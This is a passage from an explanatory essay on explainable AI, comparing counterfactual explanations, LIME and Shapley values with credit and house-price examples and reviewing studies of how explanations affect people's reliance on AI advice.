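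If the effect turns out to be real, the explainer should say so. "The model predicts a lower price even though the house is larger, because large houses here are expensive to heat" answers the question a surprised owner would ask. A language model might obscure the surprising effect instead. In the credit dataset that Van den Bulck and colleagues used, three feature values, including a "critical" credit history, sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described them correctly.

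### Trust that an explanation has not earned

Miller suggests that if the goal is to create trust, simplicity, generality and coherence with prior beliefs should count at least as much as an explanation's likelihood. But people may then come to trust a model that doesn't deserve it. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation agrees with what the doctor already thinks, even though the model does not. They also imagine a bank that tells a rejected woman she would have got the loan with a higher income, longer job tenure and a smaller loan amount, but deliberately hides that she would have got it as a man. The bank's explanation is true, contrastive and limited to three reasons, so it meets several of Molnar's criteria.

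In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect reliance by having 240 people assess used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. With explanations, participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overall, correct decisions rose from about 62% to 65%. Participants did better because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right, and there was no sign that they got better at spotting its errors.

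Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photos and its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, participants rejected 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they could not see the assessments. But the researchers had designed the experiment so that the advice was no more likely to be correct when the two agreed.

Plain language may be riskiest for the lay readers Molnar has in mind. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases where people initially disagreed with a wrong AI suggestion. When given text explanations, people without AI experience switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience. The experienced group switched most often when shown bar charts, at 59.0%. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people coped best with wrong predictions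 under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

These results are a serious warning, but they don't show that human-friendly explanations are worse than complete ones, because Mishra and colleagues compared explanations with no explanations and didn't test short contrastive ones against full lists of causes. Trusting a system too little also leads to mistakes. Participants in their experiment overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in only 9.7%. They would have been right 75% of the time by always following the system, but the best-performing group was right only 66.9% of the time.

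The effect also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies. In one, adding an explanation raised confidence but not accuracy. In another, people with explanations were the most likely both to follow correct predictions and to recover from wrong ones.

Feedback may matter more than the explanation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants adjusted to the quality of an AI adviser only when they learned the true answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A bank can show its loan officers which approved borrowers later defaulted, but a rejected applicant never finds out whether they would have repaid. The applicant therefore has little chance to learn whether the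 model deserves trust.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller later proposed "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system helps a person rule out unlikely options and shows evidence for and against the ones they want to consider, rather than recommending an answer and defending it. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask to see the evidence for and against that diagnosis, and how it compares with the evidence for bronchitis, before making the decision. This should make the doctor less likely to accept an explanation just because it is neat, since they also see what it would have left out.

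In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version based on weight of evidence, which measures how much more likely an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, if 40% of borrowers who default missed an earlier payment, compared with 20% of those who repay, a missed payment is twice as likely among defaulters and is therefore evidence of default. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than with recommendations or with explanations alone, but they rejected good advice slightly more often than participants who received recommendations.

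*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) was less encouraging. It found no significant improvement in decisions when people were shown evidence on both sides. Participants engaged little with the evidence, which seems to have limited its benefit.

Evaluative AI also suits some explainees better than others. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) presents it as a way to support expert decisions, and describes the usual approach of recommending and explaining as helpful for simple or large-scale automated decisions. A rejected loan applicant has no diagnosis to make and mainly wants to know what went wrong. The bank could still use part of the idea by naming the strongest point in the applicant's favour alongside the reasons for rejection.

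## Producing the explanation with counterfactuals, LIME or Shapley values

To answer "Why not 390,000?", the house price website needs a house to compare with, which a counterfactual method can find. The user supplies the outcome, and the method looks for the most similar case that has it. Dandl and Molnar call counterfactuals human-friendly because they are contrastive, comparing the current case with one that has a different prediction, and selective, usually changing only a few features.

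Under the earlier formula, the renovated 420,000-euro house would cost 390,000 euros if it were 15 m² smaller, had no balconies, or were unrenovated but 5 m² larger. Somebody has to define "most similar" before a program can choose among these counterfactuals.

### One score for closeness

Wachter and colleagues introduced counterfactuals as a way of explaining predictions in 2017. As Dandl and Molnar describe it, their method looks for the changed case x′ with the lowest value of this loss:

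L = λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original case, y′ is the outcome the user wants, and f(x′) is the model's prediction for the changed case. The first term is the squared distance between that prediction and y′. The second term, d, divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of all cases from the median value, and adds up the results. If the MAD for size is 20 m², a change of 15 m² counts as 0.75. Dividing by the MAD puts features on a common scale, so it doesn't matter whether the data are in square metres or square feet.

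The weight λ determines how much missing the target matters compared with changing the features. Users set a tolerance for the miss, and the program finds a λ that achieves it. Slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) give the steps from Molnar's book:

1. Start with a low λ and a random case.
2. Minimise the loss from that starting point.
3. If the prediction misses the target by more than the tolerance, raise λ and minimise again from the latest result.
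4. Repeat from other random cases, and return the whole list or the counterfactual with the lowest loss.

Suppose an applicant has a 30% chance of repaying, the target is 50%, and each MAD of extra income adds 10 percentage points. Up to λ = 25, the loss is lowest if income stays the same. At λ = 100 the prediction reaches 45%, and at λ = 500 it reaches 49%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the search stops there. A bank that approves loans at 50% would still reject an applicant who did what the counterfactual suggested. It should set the target slightly above its threshold, for example at 52%.

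The loss does not include the number of features changed. Dandl and Molnar point out that raising ten features by 1 gives the same distance as raising one feature by 10. The length of the explanation therefore depends on the model. If the model adds up effects, as the house price formula does, changing the feature with the most effect per MAD usually reaches the desired prediction with the least distance. But if the first small change to each feature has more effect than further changes, changing many features a little takes less distance, and the applicant could be given ten things to change.

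The scaling also causes problems for the unusual features that Molnar wants to highlight. If more than half of all houses have no balcony, the MAD for balconies is zero, and the program can't divide by it. Someone has to pick another scale, and that choice can determine whether balconies ever appear in an explanation.

Categorical features such as job type are also hard to handle. Wachter and colleagues suggested a separate run for each combination of categories, but six features with ten categories each would require a million runs. The loss also doesn't penalize unrealistic results, such as a 20 m² flat with ten rooms.

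### Four objectives and a loan application

Dandl and Molnar also describe a method that they published with Martin Binder and Bernd Bischl in 2020. It has four separate objectives:

- **Reach the target.** This is zero if the prediction is in the desired range, and otherwise the distance to that range.
- **Stay close to the original case.** This is the average change across all features. For a number, the method divides the change by the feature's range in the data. For a category, any change counts as 1.
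- **Change few features.** This is a simple count.
- **Stay near real data.** This is the distance from the counterfactual to the most similar real case, on the same scale as closeness.

The method keeps the objectives separate instead of combining them into one score, so nobody has to choose weights. A genetic algorithm creates many altered copies of the original case, combines and randomly changes the better ones, and keeps the best half, with a preference for variety. After many rounds, it returns a set of counterfactuals that balance the objectives in different ways.

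In their example, a 58-year-old woman in an unskilled job wants to borrow 6,143 over 48 months for a car. A model trained on German credit data gives her a 24.2% chance of being a good credit risk, and the aim is to raise that above 50%. Here are six of the ten counterfactuals. Lower is better in both distance columns.

| Changes | Number | Distance from her | Distance from real data | Prediction |
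|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled job, 20 months shorter | 2 | 0.108 | 0.036 | 50.1% |
| Skilled job, 24 months shorter | 2 | 0.114 | 0.029 | 52.5% |
| Skilled job, 24 months shorter, 3 years younger | 3 | 0.120 | 0.024 | 51.5% |
| Male, 24 months shorter, 3 years younger | 3 | 0.195 | 0.012 | 50.1% |
| Male, skilled job, 24 months shorter, 30 years younger | 4 | 0.285 | 0.005 | 59.0% |
| Male, 24 months shorter, 4 years younger, 1,254 less | 4 | 0.204 | 0.002 | 50.6% |

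In this example, brevity conflicts with realism. The first counterfactual needs only two changes but is the furthest from real data, while the last needs four and closely resembles an actual customer. Extra changes give the search more freedom to match someone in the data. Realism matters because a model's prediction is harder to trust for a combination of features that was rare in its training data.

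For a letter to the applicant, the first counterfactual is still the better choice, since she can't become younger or male. But its use is limited too. Only three of the ten counterfactuals don't change her age or sex, and all three require a skilled job. Shortening the loan from 48 to 28 months would also raise her repayments from about 128 to 219 a month before interest. The model may predict a lower risk for the shorter loan, but she might not be able to afford the repayments.

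The results are more useful to someone checking the model for bias. If the loan is 24 months shorter and the applicant is three years younger, the model predicts 51.5% for a woman in a skilled job and 50.1% for a man in an unskilled one. Being male therefore raises the prediction for this applicant nearly as much as having a skilled job. An auditor should then change only her sex and rerun the model, because all four counterfactuals that make her male also make her younger.

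If a bank searches only for changes the applicant can make, it leaves out ethnicity, and LMU Munich's lecture slides *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs)* warn that this could hide racial bias. It makes sense to run one search for the applicant, with age and sex fixed, and another for the auditor, with every feature free to change.

R users don't have to program the search for counterfactuals themselves. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) put three counterfactual methods into one package and compared their quality and running time. mlr3book's *Model Interpretation* covers counterfactuals alongside other explanation tools.

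### Which counterfactuals to report

The ten results are an example of what Molnar calls the Rashomon effect. All ten counterfactuals are correct about the model, but each is an incomplete explanation. Dandl and Molnar say that counterfactuals contradict each other when one changes a feature and another leaves it alone. That is a bit strong, because the counterfactuals can all be right, unlike the witnesses in the film.

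The search can also find far more than ten counterfactuals. In an example from LMU Munich, it found 69 for another credit applicant, and LMU Munich concludes that how many to show depends on what users want and how much they can take in. For an applicant, two or three that involve different changes seem enough. Dandl and Molnar give the example of one person who could double their income and another who would find it easier to move to a nearby city and earn slightly more. The bank should decide how to choose counterfactuals before it sees the results, because otherwise it can leave out any that are embarrassing.

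Dandl and Molnar see an advantage in letting people select the counterfactuals that match their previous knowledge. This choice is also a risk because of confirmation bias. A loan officer who distrusts unskilled workers could pick the first row of the table, and a campaigner who suspects sexism could pick the fourth. Each would feel confirmed without learning about the other explanation.

Tallying the changes across all ten counterfactuals makes cherry-picking harder. The loan term changes in all ten, job and age in seven each, sex in four, and the loan amount in one.

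Counterfactuals also go out of date. If the applicant spends two years training for a skilled job, the bank may have replaced the model by the time she reapplies. A counterfactual also gives her only one point to aim for, so she can't tell from it whether a 36-month loan would be enough with a larger deposit. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, argue that a satisfactory explanation also needs an equation that supports the counterfactual. For the house, "15 m² less would bring the price down to 390,000" is much more useful when followed by "because the model counts 2,000 euros per square metre". Few models allow such a simple equation, but a bank can at least state the effect of each change separately.

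### LIME

*Human-friendly Explanations* singles out LIME for keeping explanations short. Molnar's newer chapter, *LIME*, still calls the method's explanations human-friendly, but only "possibly contrastive", and recommends using the method with great care.

To build its simple model, LIME varies the features at random, gets the complex model's prediction for each artificial case, and gives more weight to cases that resemble the one being explained. The user decides how many features the simple model may use, so anyone following Molnar's advice can set the limit at three. The simple model can also use features that are easier to understand than the complex model's. For example, if the complex model uses abstract scores calculated from a survey, LIME can explain its predictions with the survey answers.

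The main difficulty is deciding how similar a case must be to count. LIME's Python software uses a default width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and Molnar asks where the 0.75 comes from. The width can reverse an explanation. In the earlier example of large houses that are expensive to heat, suppose a model predicts 250,000 euros for 100 m², 350,000 for 150 m² and 330,000 for 200 m², and we want to explain its prediction for a house of 175 m². A straight line through the two nearest points falls by 400 euros per square metre. If the 100 m² house counts equally, the best-fitting line rises by 800 euros per square metre.

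Molnar advises trying different widths and seeing whether the explanations make sense. This is risky, because most people expect larger houses to cost more and may settle on a width that confirms this. It is safer to choose the width based on the comparison the explainee wants, and then check how well the simple model fits within that width.

LIME has no built-in foil, but adding one is easy. The user multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the two cases in that feature, then compares the total with the gap between the model's predictions. In the heating example, the narrow version implies that the 175 m² house costs 30,000 euros less than the 100 m² one. The model predicts that it costs 90,000 euros more, so the foil is too far away for this explanation.

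The results can also change when LIME draws a new random sample. Running LIME repeatedly and reporting only the reasons that recur would help, but this can't correct a badly chosen kernel width.

For text, LIME varies a comment by removing words, so it can't identify missing words that would have changed the prediction. Molnar shows a spam filter that reacts to the word "channel". LIME identifies this word in a spam comment, but it identifies none in a harmless comment about the singer Psy, because removing any one word leaves the prediction unchanged. Someone who asks why that comment isn't spam may need to know which words are missing.

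### Shapley values

Shapley values use the average prediction as the foil. Suppose houses average 135 m² and half a balcony, and a quarter are renovated. The average predicted price is then 337,500 euros. Our 420,000-euro house costs 82,500 more, of which size accounts for 30,000, balconies for 22,500 and renovation for 30,000.

If the user has a particular house in mind, the website can use that house as the reference instead of the whole dataset. With the price formula, the values then equal the differences in the earlier table of comparison houses, and the list gets shorter because features the two houses share drop out.

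Shapley values can give a share to every feature that affects the prediction, so someone has to shorten the list. A bank whose model uses fifty features could show the top three and add up the rest, but a small total can hide large effects that cancel out. The bank could also group related features and calculate one value for, say, everything to do with savings.

A Shapley value is also a poor guide to what a person should change. One bank might approve applicants only if they have both a high income and a guarantor, while another requires only one of the two. An applicant with neither is rejected and asks why a friend with both was approved. At both banks, Shapley values attribute half the difference to income and half to the guarantor. But the applicant needs to change both at the first bank and only one at the second, which a counterfactual would show.

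The values also depend on how the software fills in features it has not yet revealed. Suppose a model gives people with high incomes an 80% chance of repaying and those with low incomes 40%, and ignores postcodes. Half the applicants have high incomes and live in one postcode, while the rest have low incomes and live in another. If the software draws the missing features independently, a low income gets −20 points and the postcode gets zero. If it draws only values that fit what it has already revealed, the income and the postcode get −10 each, because the income can be inferred from the postcode. *We need to explain our explanations* makes the general point that feature importance depends on such choices as well as on the model and the case. The bank should draw the missing features independently if it wants to tell an applicant what the model used.

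Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva report in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* that, for some models, even exactly computed SHAP scores (Shapley values applied to predictions) mislead people about which features have more influence. This is a particular concern when the explainee sees only the three top-ranked features.

| Molnar's property | Counterfactuals | LIME | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
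| Contrastive | Yes, with an outcome the user chooses | Only if someone adds a foil | Yes, with the average or a chosen case |
| Selected | Usually, if the method limits the number of changes | Yes, the user sets the number | No, someone has to cut or group the list |
| Social | Can leave out changes the person can't make | Can use more familiar features than the model does | Can use a reference case that suits the person |
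| Focused on the abnormal | Not by design | Not by design | Often, when the foil is the average |
| Truthful | Exact for the changed case | Approximate, and only for similar cases | Adds up to the exact gap, but the ranking can mislead |
| Consistent with prior beliefs | People may pick the one they agree with | People may pick the width they agree with | No adjustment for beliefs |
| General and probable | Covers one changed case, which may be unrealistic | Covers similar cases if the fit is good | Covers one prediction |

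Counterfactuals are the best starting point for a rejected applicant who wants to know what to do next. Shapley values suit someone who wants to know how much each feature contributed. LIME produces short lists of features, but it is the hardest to recommend for tabular data because its explanations depend so much on the kernel width.

### What users prefer and what they understand

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones in smart homes and offices, where fixed rules control the devices. Their program discards explanations with more than three changes and favours changes that users can make, much as Molnar would advise. But this can fail. In one of their examples, Alice walks into her living room, wants it dark and finds the lamp on. The program explains that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty.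 This explanation is short and true, and Alice could make the change by leaving, but it doesn't help her because she wants to sit in the dark.

The researchers showed 17 people, whom they knew through personal contacts, six scenes in which a device did something puzzling. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. Causal explanations came first slightly more often than counterfactuals but also came last more often, so neither type was a clear favourite. People tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and could.

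Participants rated the language of the causal explanations much higher than that of the counterfactuals, at 4.24 on average compared with 2.94. They rated the content of the counterfactuals slightly higher, at 3.65 compared with 3.53, but with so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance. The language ratings may reflect the program's stiff template more than counterfactuals in general.

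The causal and counterfactual explanations also did not always contain comparable information. In one scene, the causal explanation for why a speaker was silent was that no rule had been executed, while the counterfactual explanation was that the speaker would be on if there were no meeting. Participants who preferred the counterfactual may have done so only because it gave an actual reason.

None of this measures understanding. LMU Munich reports a finding from psychology that counterfactuals make users feel they understand a model better without improving their understanding, but gives no details of the experiments. A bank could test this by showing people an explanation and then asking them to predict the model's decision on a new application. If they feel more confident but predict no better, the explanation hasn't helped them understand the model, only made them more willing to accept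 its decision.
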